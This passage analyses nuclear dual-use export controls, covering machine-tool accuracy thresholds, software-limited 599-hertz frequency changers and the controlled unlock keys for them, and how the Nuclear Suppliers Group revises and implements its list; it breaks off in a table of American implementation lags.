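The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has replaced the 1988 edition of its test several times, but the NSG still uses it. The United States uses the 2006 edition for the same entry, so its numbers are a quarter lower: 4.5 micrometres instead of 6, 3 instead of 4, and 22.5 instead of 30. *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the bureau adjusted the values so that both lists would cover the same machines. Without that explanation, a reader would conclude from the lower numbers that the United States had relaxed the control.

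Each American number is exactly three-quarters of the NSG's. The two editions don't differ by a constant factor, though, because they treat random error differently. In the test, the axis visits each target several times. The tester works out the average error at each target and the standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the repeated attempts scatter. Let M be the gap between the highest and lowest average errors along the axis, and suppose that s is the same everywhere. The 1988 edition allows for three standard deviations of scatter on either side, and the 2006 edition for two. The accuracy, A, is then:

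A (1988) = M + 6s

A (2006) = M + 4s

The three machines in this table are invented. All have an accuracy of exactly 6 micrometres under the 1988 edition, so all fall just outside the NSG's threshold.

| Main source of error | M (µm) | s (µm) | A, 1988 edition (µm) | A, 2006 edition (µm) | Repeatability, 4s (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Mixed | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
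| Consistent error | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The factor of three-quarters is exact only when M is twice s, as in the second row. The American wording covers the first machine, but the NSG's does not. If the third machine were slightly better, the NSG's wording would cover it and the American wording would not. The bureau says the scope is the same, which is probably fair for typical machines but can't be true of every machine near the threshold.

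The last column of the table matters for a separate control, the Wassenaar Arrangement's machine-tool entry. Wassenaar, Cocom's successor, is a group of governments that coordinates export controls on arms and on dual-use goods with military uses. American, British and EU regulations include both the Wassenaar and NSG entries, usually as 2B001 and 2B201 respectively. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks each entry with a letter for the group it came from.

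The two groups' accuracy limits for lathes diverged after Wassenaar's 2012 plenary. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2013) records the reduction of the US limit from 4.5 to 3.0 micrometres. Wassenaar's limit then no longer covered a lathe accurate to 4 micrometres, but the nuclear limit still did. Wassenaar governments revised their machine-tool texts again in December 2014, according to the Federal Register (2015), and their entry now uses a different measure, unidirectional positioning repeatability.

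Repeatability is how closely an axis returns to the same place when it approaches from the same direction. It ignores any error that is the same every time. This makes it a more practical measure, because an owner can measure a consistent error once and program the machine to correct for it, but cannot correct scatter this way. Under the 2006 edition, the third machine in the table looks like the least accurate. If its owner corrected all the consistent error, its accuracy under the 1988 edition would improve from 6 micrometres to 1.2, far better than the other two could reach. Under the accuracy rule, a weapons programme could buy such a machine without a licence and correct it afterwards. The NSG counts "all compensations available", but that may not include a correction the buyer makes later.

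An exporter needs accuracy figures from the 1988 test for one entry and repeatability figures from the 2014 edition for the other. The repeatability rules, in a text from the Council of the EU, allow the maker to average results from five machines and require it to disregard measurement uncertainty. They also require a new check every eighteen months for models within 0.7 micrometres of the limit. A machine may need a licence under either entry, both or neither. Software that corrects its consistent errors can make it subject to the NSG's accuracy rule without changing its repeatability.

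### What was on sale in 2009

The Commerce Department published detailed figures on the accuracy of commercial machine tools in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009). The department surveyed 20 producers and 109 distributors in the American market, along with customers those firms named, and collected specifications from websites, brochures and trade shows.

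Among machines with less than two metres of travel on every linear axis, the American models ranged from 3 to 35 micrometres under the ISO test, the Chinese from 8 to 12, and the Taiwanese from 8 to 10. Most makers did not say which edition of the test they used. If it was one of the newer editions, the NSG's threshold was equivalent to about 4.5 micrometres, and the best Chinese model, at 8, was still much less accurate than that.

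These figures rest on limited data. Watts and colleagues found 112 Chinese models but could compare only the 23 that came with a named test standard. Even results under named standards were hard to compare. One machine had an accuracy of 8 micrometres under the ISO test and 4 under a Japanese standard that was supposed to be equivalent to ISO's 1997 edition. Perhaps its maker had written the second figure as plus or minus 4, a range of 8.

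A single survey also cannot show how fast accuracy was improving. Wassenaar's change to 3.0 micrometres suggests that governments thought ordinary lathes had become more accurate by 2012, although they may have made the change for other reasons. The 2009 figures show no sign that Chinese five-axis machines had passed the accuracy threshold.

They needed a licence anyway, as did an American machine accurate only to 35 micrometres, because all had five axes. This over-capture arose because more ordinary businesses wanted five-axis machines, not because the machines performed better. Aerospace and medical firms had once been the main buyers, but by 2009 the stated uses on licence applications included moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. Customers told the survey that one five-axis machine could replace several simpler ones and save time. The crossing-time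 formula in the previous section does not describe this kind of erosion, because it assumes that products start below a threshold and improve until they reach it.

### The foreign-availability finding

Watts and colleagues then asked whether buyers could get such machines without American help. They found 45 local companies making 183 models of five-axis milling machines and related types in places for which American exporters needed a licence. Taiwan had 22 of the companies, China had 20, and Brazil, India and Russia had one each. None of the companies had received an American export licence for controlled machine tools or the related software and technology.

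The law also required foreign machines to be of comparable quality. The control list mentioned only one quality, the number of axes, so any five-axis machine might have passed. Most of the firms surveyed, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, thought the best measure would be volumetric accuracy, which is the error in the tool's position anywhere in the machine's working space. But no standard for it was in wide use, so Watts and colleagues used linear accuracy instead.

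They concluded that China and Taiwan had enough comparable machines to make the American control ineffective. This finding covers only machines with less than two metres of travel that are accurate to 8 micrometres or worse, and machines with longer travel that are accurate to 16 micrometres or worse. The best American machines were much more accurate. They had too little evidence to reach a finding on grinding machines, which make parts for gyroscopes and missile guidance.

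The recommendations follow the detailed finding more closely. Watts and colleagues advised the government to let exporters ship the less accurate five-axis machines to controlled destinations without individual licences. They also wanted it to persuade Wassenaar and the NSG to add a linear accuracy limit to the five-axis criterion, and to work towards a volumetric one. Their other recommendations were to speed up licensing for China and to fit machines with devices that prevent misuse. Several Japanese makers, including Mori Seiki, Mazak and Okuma, already fitted sensors that disabled a machine if somebody moved it from its original site.

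The NSG had not adopted the accuracy limit by July 2023. Its list still covers general-purpose milling machines with five contouring axes at almost any accuracy. It exempts machines that are more than two metres long and have an accuracy worse than 30 micrometres.

### The industry's case and the Defense Department's

American machine-tool builders had been arguing for decontrol for years. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul Freedenberg*, Freedenberg (2005) presented the case of the Association For Manufacturing Technology to a congressional commission on China. Any Cocom member could veto a sale, but after Cocom ended in 1994, each government decided for itself. Freedenberg said that the US government then refused more than half of licence applications while European governments approved the same kinds of machine, so China got what it wanted and American firms became known as unreliable suppliers.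 In *Export controls spin out of control*, he called the five-axis machine a mature technology, almost forty years old, and argued that nobody could keep it from an economy the size of China's.

The government's own figures support some of this. Officials denied only three of 217 applications for five-axis machines between 2001 and 2007, and approved 33 for China, so refusals were rare by then, whatever had happened in the 1990s. Delay was a more serious problem. Licences for China took three and a half months on average, and a third took five months or more. Swiss exporters waited two to four weeks, but exporters elsewhere in Europe and in Japan waited about three months, almost as long as the Americans.

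The cost to American producers is harder to establish. They estimated that export controls had lost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, but one company accounted for $65 million of that. Low licence use is also weak evidence that delay drove customers away. Exporters used only 23 per cent of the licences issued from 2004 to 2007, but most of the unused ones belonged to a single company, which used six of its 90. Without that company, the rate was 48 per cent, about normal for American export licences.

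The customer survey further weakens the industry's case. Three-quarters of the American customers surveyed had bought five-axis machines from foreign producers, although they needed no export licence to buy at home. They said foreign models were more widely available, and more of them preferred foreign machines for precision than preferred American ones. American firms probably lost some sales in China because of licensing, but licensing cannot explain why they were losing customers in the United States. Freedenberg himself testified that China's undervalued currency was the most significant competitive problem.

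The main source for the Defense Department's position is Freedenberg, who opposed it. By this account, the department had held since a 1976 report by its science board that keeping know-how from potential adversaries mattered more than denying them finished products. It regarded advanced machine tools as the key to China's capacity to build advanced weapons. The department's 2007 Military Critical Technologies List, which Watts and colleagues cite, gives more specific reasons, connecting turning, milling and grinding machines with large aircraft structures, quiet submarine propellers, turbine blades, gyroscope parts and nuclear weapons.

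Sales within China partly confirmed the concern. The Jinan No. 2 company had sold large five-axis machines to Chinese organisations that build rockets and spacecraft, and a representative of Dalian, China's largest maker, named the military as a customer. But these were Chinese machines, so American licensing could not stop the sales. Know-how was also reaching China in ways that licences for finished machines do not cover. A Beijing aeronautical institute had a joint venture with the French builder Forest-Line to produce five-axis machines, and in 2005 Dalian bought 70 per cent of Zimmerman, a German specialist in them, partly to use its technology in China.

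The department had a better case for controlling the most accurate machines. Freedenberg conceded in 2005 that Chinese makers could not yet achieve the precision and reliability that many advanced uses required, and the 2009 accuracy figures are consistent with this. Controls on these machines may therefore have delayed China somewhat, while doing little good for five-axis machines as a whole. A limit based on both accuracy and number of axes would have separated the most accurate machines from the rest. American Machinist's *We told you so*, a response to the assessment, claimed that China could get any five-axis machine it wanted, but the assessment's finding did not support that for grinders or the most precise milling machines.

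Much of this dispute had little to do with the NSG's purpose. China already had nuclear weapons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security records that it was admitted to the NSG in 2004. The effect on nuclear proliferation depends on whether Chinese officials review Chinese makers' sales to third countries. If they do so properly, the control also covers China's twenty companies. The same reasoning does not apply to Taiwan's 22 companies, because Taiwan does not belong to the group. Suppliers do still refuse sales for nuclear uses. Watts and colleagues report two cases in which Japanese companies or the Japanese government denied five-axis machines to an American government body and an American defence contractor because the intended use was nuclear.

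### China and sanctions since 2009

Chinese factories made 126,268 numerically controlled machine tools in 2007, more than double the number in 2005. The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of progress since the assessment. If the best Chinese machines of 2009 had an accuracy of 8 micrometres and the threshold was equivalent to 4.5, they fell short by a factor of about 1.8. By the formula in the previous section, an improvement of only 3.4 per cent a year would have brought them to the threshold by the end of 2026. It would be surprising if no Chinese maker had managed that. The estimate depends on data sheets that may have used different tests, so it cannot replace a new survey.

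Governments have meanwhile added sanctions, which restrict sales to particular countries and can use much looser numbers. A schedule to British sanctions regulations, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, covers numerically controlled machine tools accurate to 30 micrometres or better if they fall outside both the NSG and Wassenaar entries. That limit is five times the NSG's for lathes and milling machines, and it also relies on the 1988 edition. It would capture many ordinary machines if it applied to all exports. A government may accept that for a few destinations, so sanctions depend less on finding the one accuracy that separates weapons work from civilian industry. Switzerland, which had the fastest licensing in 2009, published a fact sheet on machine tools and sanctions in August 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

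### From control units to software

The 1992 list controlled numerical control units, the computers that run machine tools, separately from the tools themselves. It covered units that could coordinate more than four axes, and units for two, three or four axes if they had any of several advanced features. These included the ability to receive computer-aided design data directly and turn it into machine instructions, the ability to change the tool's path during cutting in response to measurements, and room for extra circuit boards that would raise the number of axes above four. Units built into uncontrolled machines, or specially designed for them, were exempt.

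The design-data feature was a poor long-term control parameter. Any workshop would want it once its designers drew parts on computers, and it had no numerical threshold that governments could raise as the feature spread. A controller for a simple two-axis machine could be subject to export controls because it accepted a drawing file.

By July 2023 the list no longer included these hardware controls. It instead covered software that enables any combination of electronic devices to act as a numerical control unit for five or more coordinated axes, a threshold equivalent to the "more than four" of 1992. The software needs a licence whether the exporter sells it separately or installs it in a control unit. Controlling the software suits a market in which a general-purpose computer can do the work of a dedicated control cabinet. The 1992 list already had a clause on software that gave other electronic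 devices the same capability. The current text exempts software that a manufacturer designed to run a machine not covered by the machine-tool entry.

Foreign availability affects this export control too. In 2009 five-axis builders in China, Taiwan and the West used the German Siemens 840D more widely than any other control unit. Watts and colleagues knew of no foreign manufacturer that restricted the re-export of Chinese machines containing its controller. They also named four Chinese companies that already made their own five-axis control units.

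## Frequency changers and drives limited to 599 hertz

Software also determines the legal status of many frequency changers, the devices that set the speed of electric motors. Since 1992, the dual-use list has covered some frequency changers with an output of 600 hertz (cycles a second) or more. That threshold has not changed, but in 2012 the Nuclear Suppliers Group rewrote the other conditions for control, and many ordinary factory drives became controlled. Manufacturers then began selling the same drives with software that limits their output to 599 hertz or slightly less.

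### What a frequency changer does

The speed of a common alternating-current motor depends on the frequency of its supply. The magnetic field that turns the motor rotates at

n = 120f / p

revolutions a minute, where f is the frequency in hertz and p is the number of magnetic poles in the motor. On European mains electricity, at 50 hertz, a two-pole motor therefore turns at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. At 400 hertz the limit is 24,000, and at 600 hertz it is 36,000.

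A frequency changer converts the mains supply to direct current. It then switches that current on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that gives the motor alternating current at the frequency the operator wants. Danfoss' design guide *iC7-Automation Frequency Converters* (2026) covers drives from a series with versions for water, ventilation and refrigeration, and ships. Pumps and fans rarely need frequencies far above the mains, but machine tools often do. Collins's article for engineers, *FAQ* (2016), gives the example of a cutting spindle whose drive runs at 400 hertz or more.

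Gas centrifuges, like fast spindles, need frequency changers because their motors have to turn much faster than mains electricity allows, and at a steady speed. The high-frequency converters that inspectors traced in Iraq were for gas centrifuges. But a buyer who openly wants a drive for a centrifuge may have an innocent purpose. Veenhuis (2014), in *Dual Use*, a support article from the drive maker Kollmorgen, points out that pharmacology uses high-speed centrifuges with the same drive components.

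### The entries of 1992 and 2012

A frequency changer needs a licence under this entry only if it meets every condition, so dropping a condition widens the control. In the machine-tool entry, where meeting one criterion is enough, dropping a criterion narrows the control. The first column of conditions comes from the list the IAEA published in 1992. The second gives the wording agreed in 2012, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept in its July 2023 list.

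| Condition | 1992 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | None stated | Usable as a motor drive |
| Power of the multiphase output | 40 watts or more | 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Frequency | Capable of operating between 600 and 2,000 Hz | Operating at 600 Hz or more |
| Harmonic distortion | Below 10% | No condition |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.1% | Better than 0.2% |

Neither column covers changers that a maker designs especially for gas centrifuges. Those come under the stricter trigger list.

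Changing the power unit from watts to volt-amperes makes almost no difference. Volt-amperes are voltage multiplied by current, while watts measure only the part of that power that does work, so the figure in volt-amperes is never lower than the figure in watts. A changer that supplies 40 volt-amperes but only 32 watts meets the new condition and not the old one. Few industrial drives are nearly that small. The smallest model in the Danfoss guide delivers 1.3 amperes, which at 400 volts on three phases is about 900 volt-amperes (√3 × 400 × 1.3).

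Harmonic distortion is how far the output departs from a smooth wave. A drive builds its output from pulses, so its output voltage is not smooth unless the user adds a filter, which Danfoss sells as an accessory. The 10 per cent condition therefore probably excluded many ordinary drives, but this is uncertain because the 1992 entry did not specify whether to measure the voltage or the current, and the current in a motor is usually much smoother. Distortion was also a poor way to classify a drive if the result depended on a separate accessory.

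The old frequency condition was also unclear. It is most naturally read as covering any changer that could operate somewhere between 600 and 2,000 hertz. But an exporter could have argued that it covered only changers that operated across the whole range, which would have exempted a drive that stopped at 1,000 hertz. The 2012 wording rules out that argument and also covers equipment that works only above 2,000 hertz, which the old entry left out on either reading.

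The three drives in the next table are invented. Each delivers far more than 40 watts and can run a motor.

| Drive | Output frequency | Distortion | Frequency control | 1992 entry | 2012 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: milling spindle, no filter | 0–1,000 Hz | 35% | 0.05% | Outside, because of distortion | Controlled |
| B: motor test bench, with filter | 0–800 Hz | 4% | 0.15% | Outside, because of frequency control | Controlled |
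| C: fixed-speed grinding spindle, with filter | 2,400 Hz only | 3% | 0.05% | Outside, because of frequency | Controlled |

Drive A probably represents the largest group of real products, the general-purpose drives that factories buy without a filter. Drive B shows that raising the figure from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent tightens the control, because it extends the control to less precise equipment. Drives like C are probably rare.

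One change narrowed the entry by requiring that a changer be usable as a motor drive, so a power supply that cannot run a motor now falls outside it, whatever its frequency. To keep exporters from relying on product names, the governments added a note warning that equipment sold as electronic test equipment, AC power supplies, or several kinds of variable speed drive may still meet the conditions.

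### Better drives and a wider entry

Ordinary drives can come under control because they improve or because governments widen the entry. Drive A needs a licence only because its maker improved it and governments also dropped the distortion condition. Suppose its predecessor reached only 400 hertz and held its frequency to within 0.5 per cent. The predecessor falls outside both the 1992 entry and the revised one, so the 2012 change alone would not have affected it. Drive A is much better, but its distortion would still keep it outside the 1992 entry.

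If the maker had fitted drive A with a filter that cut the distortion to 5 per cent, the drive would have met all the 1992 conditions, and the control would have eroded without any change in the rules.

The manufacturers mostly describe a change in the rules. Lenze's *EC dual-use regulation*, a list of questions and answers from the German company, attributes the new licence requirement to an expansion of the controls to cover inverters that the company could previously export without authorisation. Kollmorgen's *Dual Use Changes* (2014) warned customers that without a frequency limit its products "would become dual use goods". The timing also suggests that the rule change prompted the limits. Several manufacturers introduced them across whole product families within a year or so of one another. If improvement alone had pushed drives over the old threshold, the limits would probably have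 come one model at a time over many years.

The new wording affected so many products because drives had improved. According to KEB's *Authorisation requirement according to goods list item 3A225* (2022), named after the EU and US code for this entry, all the company's frequency converters meet the conditions on power and frequency control, and only the 600-hertz condition determines which ones need a licence. If ordinary drives had still been unable to hold a frequency to within 0.2 per cent, the same change in wording would have affected manufacturers very little.

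The over-capture cannot be divided precisely between the two causes, because the manufacturers' notices describe the models on sale after the change, not those of 1992. Some of what looks like over-capture may also have been intended. By naming variable frequency drives in the note, the governments showed that they meant to cover general-purpose equipment that could do the dangerous job, though they presumably did not mean to review every sale of a milling spindle.

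The list partially exempts drives inside larger machines. A frequency changer intended for particular machinery or consumer goods, such as a machine tool or a vehicle, comes under the entry only if it can still meet the entry's conditions after removal. Even then, under a general rule of the list, officials consider whether the changer is the principal element of the whole product, given its quantity, value and technical know-how, and whether someone could feasibly remove it and use it elsewhere. A single drive in a large milling machine would usually be exempt under this rule, but a cabinet containing little except drives would be controlled.

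Companies have summarised this rule differently. Kollmorgen told customers that drives they had already bought needed no changes if they built them into larger assemblies before export, and that the concern was drives shipped separately, including as spare parts. Collins warned that the regulation also applies to firms that build drives into their own equipment. The two summaries are compatible, since a machine builder has to consider whether it needs a licence but will often find that it does not.

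### How manufacturers responded

Danfoss announced the first limit before the new rule was law in Europe or America. Its *Safety Instruction Manual* (2014), dated 10 February, gave a maximum of 590 hertz from software version 1.10, citing export control regulations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed the new wording in June 2012, so manufacturers had time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it to American regulations on 7 August 2014, and the EU followed in December.

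Kollmorgen then limited AKD and Servostar drives shipped after 15 December 2014 to 599 hertz. From 1 January 2015 Siemens limited its standard firmware, the software built into the drive, to 550 hertz for all the converters in its *SINAMICS Engineering Manual* (2015). It offered a separate "High output frequency" software licence for one product family. By September 2016 Control Techniques had also limited some products to 550 hertz, according to Collins.

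Lenze introduced the 599-hertz limit later on some of its products, in June 2017 for one series and August 2017 for another, according to its *Dual-use regulation*. For about two and a half years after the EU change, a customer outside the EU who wanted one of these drives probably had to wait for an export licence, even if the drive was for a conveyor belt. The regulation requires a licence from 600 hertz, and Lenze limits the output frequency to avoid needing one, though it writes, not quite accurately, that the regulation requires the limit itself.

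A limit of 599 hertz leaves very little margin, because a drive set to 599 that runs 0.17 per cent fast has an output just over 600. The entry covers drives with frequency control better than 0.2 per cent, so a drive that only just meets that condition could exceed 600 hertz by accident. A limit of 590 hertz leaves a margin of about 1.7 per cent, ten times as large. Danfoss does not explain why it chose 590. A Danfoss guide of May 2017 applies that limit from a later software version, and the design guide of July 2026 still includes it and asks customers who need a higher frequency to contact the company.

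Kollmorgen's notice shows most clearly how one piece of hardware came to have two legal classifications. The model numbers did not change. For the Servostar family the firmware version determines the class:

| Firmware version | Frequency limit | Export class |
|---|---|---|
| 9.50 (shipped before 15 December 2014) | None | Controlled |
| 9.50_ND0 | 599 Hz | Not controlled |
| 9.50_ND1 | None | Controlled |

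A customs officer who checked only the model number could not tell whether a drive needed a licence. Other companies put the difference into the product code. According to Beckhoff's *Dual Use*, one digit in the type code of the AX5000 servo drive (a drive for precisely controlled movement) is 1 if the drive is controlled and 0 if it is not. Early units with serial numbers below 68,000 are controlled, but their owners can ask the company to downgrade them. Beckhoff uses a letter in the type key of its economy model, the AF1000, for the same purpose, so the entry now affects even the cheap end of the market.

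Lenze drives with type designations beginning E94A or E94B need a licence, while those beginning E94C do not. The company offers both limited and unlimited i700 drives, with different main firmware versions. It also supplies customised, unlimited variants of several series that are otherwise exempt. KEB marks controlled converters on its quotations, order confirmations, invoices and delivery notes.

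The limits do not affect most customers, because most motors run well below 599 hertz. Customers with faster spindles have to order a licensed version, and distributors with old stock have to decide whether to export it under licence or have it converted. Kollmorgen offered to convert drives for free if the customer paid the freight. It left three obsolete high-frequency products under export control because it did not think they were worth converting.

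### Controls on software and keys

If a drive's frequency limit is set in software, other software might lift it. The 1992 entry for frequency changers did not mention software, although the entries for balancing machines and filament-winding machines did. The frequency changer entry covered changers "capable of" operating at the listed frequencies, and officials could have argued that a drive limited only by its firmware was still capable of reaching them.

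The 2012 text omits "capable of" and refers to changers "operating at" 600 hertz or more. A new note requires governments to consider hardware and software constraints when deciding whether a changer meets the conditions. This gives a software-limited drive a legal basis for exemption but does not guarantee it, because officials can examine how the limit works and conclude that it is too weak to count. The American version of the note, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains it, also requires that both kinds of constraint be considered, but does not reserve the decision for the government.

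A drive's maximum frequency also depends partly on how fast its hardware can switch current, and sometimes on how the user runs the motor. Lenze's *9400HL and Dual-Use* gives a maximum of 1,000 hertz for one licensed variant under servo control but only 599 hertz under a simpler control method, so classifying that variant by the lower figure alone would be wrong.

The list now also controls the means of removing a software limit. One clause covers software, encryption keys and codes specially designed to "enhance or release" the performance of an uncontrolled changer so that it meets the conditions for control. Another covers software that does the same for a changer that is already controlled. If a drive's hardware can reach 1,000 hertz but its firmware limits it to 599, the maker can export the drive without a licence under this entry, but needs one to send the customer a key that removes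 the limit.

In effect, the governments have moved the licensing decision from the hardware to the software that removes its limit. This suits a market in which manufacturers such as Siemens sell performance as a software option. It also means that a sale can need official review years after the hardware was exported, even if only a file crosses the border. Kollmorgen applies the rule to its own firmware. Veenhuis explains that exporting the unlimited version requires a permit even without a drive, and that the company will not send it until the customer has returned an acknowledgement form. The list also controls the technology for developing, producing or using such software.

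The list's general software rules still let a manufacturer that legally exported a drive send software corrections to the original customer, provided that the corrections only fix defects and do not improve the drive's performance. They also exempt software that is in the public domain or on unrestricted retail sale, so the release controls work only as long as manufacturers keep the unlocking software and keys private.

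In 2013 the governments extended the idea to high-speed cameras, which weapons scientists use to photograph explosions. The clauses on software and keys are nearly identical to those for motor drives, which suggests that the governments saw software-limited products as a general problem. The similarity is not evidence that the clauses have stopped anyone.

### Whether a limited drive defeats the control

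Designing to the threshold means building or configuring a product so that it falls just outside the controls. An AI developer might do this by keeping a training run slightly below a compute limit. The practice is legal, and the makers of 599-hertz drives advertise it, but it arguably defeats the purpose of the control list entry.

Manufacturers chose 599 hertz because of the law. A drive that stops there is no safer than one that reaches 600, since nothing physical happens to a motor between the two frequencies. More importantly, a limited drive may have hardware that could run much faster once a key removes the limit. A lathe with an accuracy of 6.1 micrometres also falls just short of the control threshold, but it has no extra accuracy to unlock. Officials never see the sale of a limited drive, so if the buyer later overcomes the limit, they have lost the chance to refuse it. A government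 with a secret enrichment programme has more time and engineering skill to spend on overcoming the limit than an ordinary customer.

On the other view, the limited drive is what the control was supposed to produce. The governments wanted to stop unreviewed sales of drives that run at 600 hertz or more. A factory that needs 200 hertz now gets a drive that cannot go above 599 as delivered, and officials have one fewer harmless application to read. Anybody who wants higher frequencies has to ask for them, which at least gives a licensing officer a name and a stated purpose. Even an imperfect limit is an improvement on the situation before 2012, when many of the same drives were probably exported without a limit or a licence.

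The disagreement is mostly about how well the limits hold. The manufacturers have clearly tried to stop users from simply changing the limit in a menu. KEB's limited converters report an error and switch off the output if the frequency passes 599 hertz, and the user cannot change the value. Lenze says it separated its firmware versions so that customers could not bypass the regulation with a download. New Kollmorgen drives do not accept the old firmware, and an older drive that receives the limited version cannot go back to the old one. But these are the companies' own descriptions, and none of them reports an independent test. The companies also have a commercial interest in officials accepting the limits.

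Drives sold before the limits existed are a separate weakness. Kollmorgen stopped distributing its old firmware but allowed customers to keep using it on drives they already owned. Any such gap should shrink as old equipment wears out, but supply from other countries may continue. According to Collins, China has similar regulations, but a manufacturer in a country without them could sell drives without the frequency limit to anybody.

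A drive that falls outside this entry can still need a licence for other reasons. KEB reminds customers about sanctions lists, controls on particular countries and controls based on intended use. Danfoss adds that the United States restricts drives with a capacity between 300 and 600 hertz for certain countries. That range includes every limited drive described here, so a 599-hertz limit does not avoid the American restriction for those countries. British sanctions on machine tools similarly use a far looser accuracy threshold than the dual-use list.

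Software limits seem to help the control more than they undermine it, at least in the ordinary trade that makes up most sales. The case is weaker for a determined state buyer, because stopping one depends more on the strength of the lock than on licensing keys and firmware. Governments have some influence over that strength because, under the 2012 note, they can treat a drive with a poor lock as if it had none. The maker would then need a licence for every export of the drive that the entry covers.

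## How the list is revised and how long it takes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on the new frequency-changer entry in June 2012, but it had no legal force in a country until its government wrote it into national regulations. The United States took a little over two years to do so, and the EU took about two and a half. Other American changes took from three months to ten years.

### From a proposal to a national rule

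The group has no secretariat or general budget, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). So in practice, a government has to notice a problem and propose new wording. The proposal goes to the Consultative Group, a standing body that meets between the annual plenary meetings. The Consultative Group can refer technical questions to a Technical Experts Group, which meets only when needed. It may ask the experts whether to add or remove entries, whether any parameters are obsolete, and whether the list accounts for new technology. The experts make recommendations but cannot change the list.

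The plenary decides by consensus, so any of the 48 governments can block a change. Governments can also approve a change between plenaries by "silent approval", which normally means that a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. They used this procedure in December 2009 to update the standard for testing measuring machines.

The group posts the new text on its website after each plenary. Every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA, which publishes a new version of INFCIRC/254. According to the group, each government chooses whether to act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA's version. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports of goods made for nuclear use, said in *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards* (2014) that governments were to carry out changes as soon as possible after approval. A government that waited for the IAEA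 would have started work on the July 2023 changes only in April 2026.

The last step depends on national law. The United States rewrites each entry in its own regulations. South Africa adopts the whole list by reference, in a declaration under its *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act* (1993) that cites the IAEA circular of 29 July 2022. This saves redrafting, but later changes to the list have no effect in South African law until the government cites a newer circular.

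### Thirteen versions since 1992

Most of these dates come from the IAEA's index of the circular. The index dates the first version to September 1992, although the agency issued the text in July.

| Version of Part 2 | Published | Time since previous numbered version |
|---|---|---|
| Rev.1 | July 1992 | – |
| Rev.2 | 1 October 1995 | 3 years 3 months |
| Rev.3 | 24 February 1998 | 2 years 5 months |
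| Rev.4 | 9 March 2000 | 2 years |
| Rev.5 | 16 May 2003 | 3 years 2 months |
| Rev.6 | 23 February 2005 | 1 year 9 months |
| Rev.7 | 20 March 2006 | 1 year 1 month |
| Rev.8 | 30 June 2010 | 4 years 3 months |
| Rev.9 | 13 November 2013 | 3 years 4 months |
| Rev.10 | 8 November 2016 | 3 years |
| Rev.11 | 18 October 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Rev.12 | 29 July 2022 | 2 years 9 months |
| Rev.13 | 21 April 2026 | 3 years 9 months |

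The IAEA also published a modification of Rev.2 in March 1996 and a corrected Rev.10 in February 2018. The average gap between numbered versions is about two years and ten months, much longer than the yearly interval that Goodman and colleagues wanted for computers. But the dates make the group look slower than it is, since one version can contain decisions from several plenaries.

### Agreement since 2022

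Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all belong to the group, and each can block a change. Even so, the political conflict over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not stop the technical work. Governments agreed changes at the Warsaw plenary four months later and again in 2023 and 2025, and they issued an updated list in July 2024.

The changes of July 2023 affected three entries on the dual-use list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) gives a reason for each:

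- Platinised catalysts now need a licence only if they are wet-proofed. The group said that this reduced the scope of the control.
- The entry for composite tubes now covers inside diameters of up to 650 millimetres instead of 400, but only if the walls are no thicker than 12 millimetres. The wider range matches the sizes of centrifuge that the trigger list covers.
- Columns for distilling very cold hydrogen come under control at pressures of 0.1 to 1 megapascal instead of 0.5 to 5, and at temperatures of 15 to 35 kelvin instead of anything up to 35. The group cited new ways of making heavy water.

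In 2025 governments narrowed the temperature range for turboexpanders to match how the machines really operate, and extended the entry to helium.

Output was also modest before the war. The comparison table in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.11/Part 2*, which covers the three years to 2019, lists one new item, one deletion, a note on software and two small clarifications. The only visible sign of delay is in publication. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Chair's Corner*, the group's chair planned to send the decisions of 2023 to 2025 to the IAEA in 2025, but the agency did not publish them until April 2026, about nine months after the group announced the last of them. In 2022, publication followed the plenary within about a month. There is no evidence that politics caused the later delay.

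Governments have also revised the lists while deadlocked on other matters. At the 2013 Prague plenary, they completed the largest revision in the list's history, although Arms Control Today reported that they were still arguing over whether to admit India. The group had 48 participating governments then, the same number as now. But its meetings are confidential and it announces only what it agrees on, so a proposal that one government blocked would leave no public record. Political conflict may therefore have prevented some changes without stopping the process.

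### The fundamental review of 2010 to 2013

Most revisions cover only a few entries, but at the 2010 plenary in Christchurch, governments decided to review both lists in full. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement* (2013) gives the purpose as keeping pace with "advances in technology, market trends and security challenges".

Experts from the participating governments carried out the review over three years in a forum called the Dedicated Meeting of Technical Experts. The review produced 54 amendments to the trigger list and the dual-use list together. Governments adopted them in stages, many at the Seattle plenary in June 2012 and the last 28 at the Prague plenary on 13–14 June 2013. In Prague the governments also set up the current Technical Experts Group, so that experts would examine the lists regularly without another review of this size.

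### How long the United States took

The Commerce Department put the dual-use results into American law on 7 August 2014 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014), a rule that also dealt with a backlog going back to 2004. A second rule followed on 18 August 2023, according to WorldECR's *US amends EAR to conform with export controls agreed with NSG* (2023). Together with the 1997 oscilloscope removal, these two rules give eight measurements of how long the United States took to enact changes it had agreed to.

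| Decision | Agreed | American rule | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscilloscopes removed | May 1997 | August 1997 | 0.2 |
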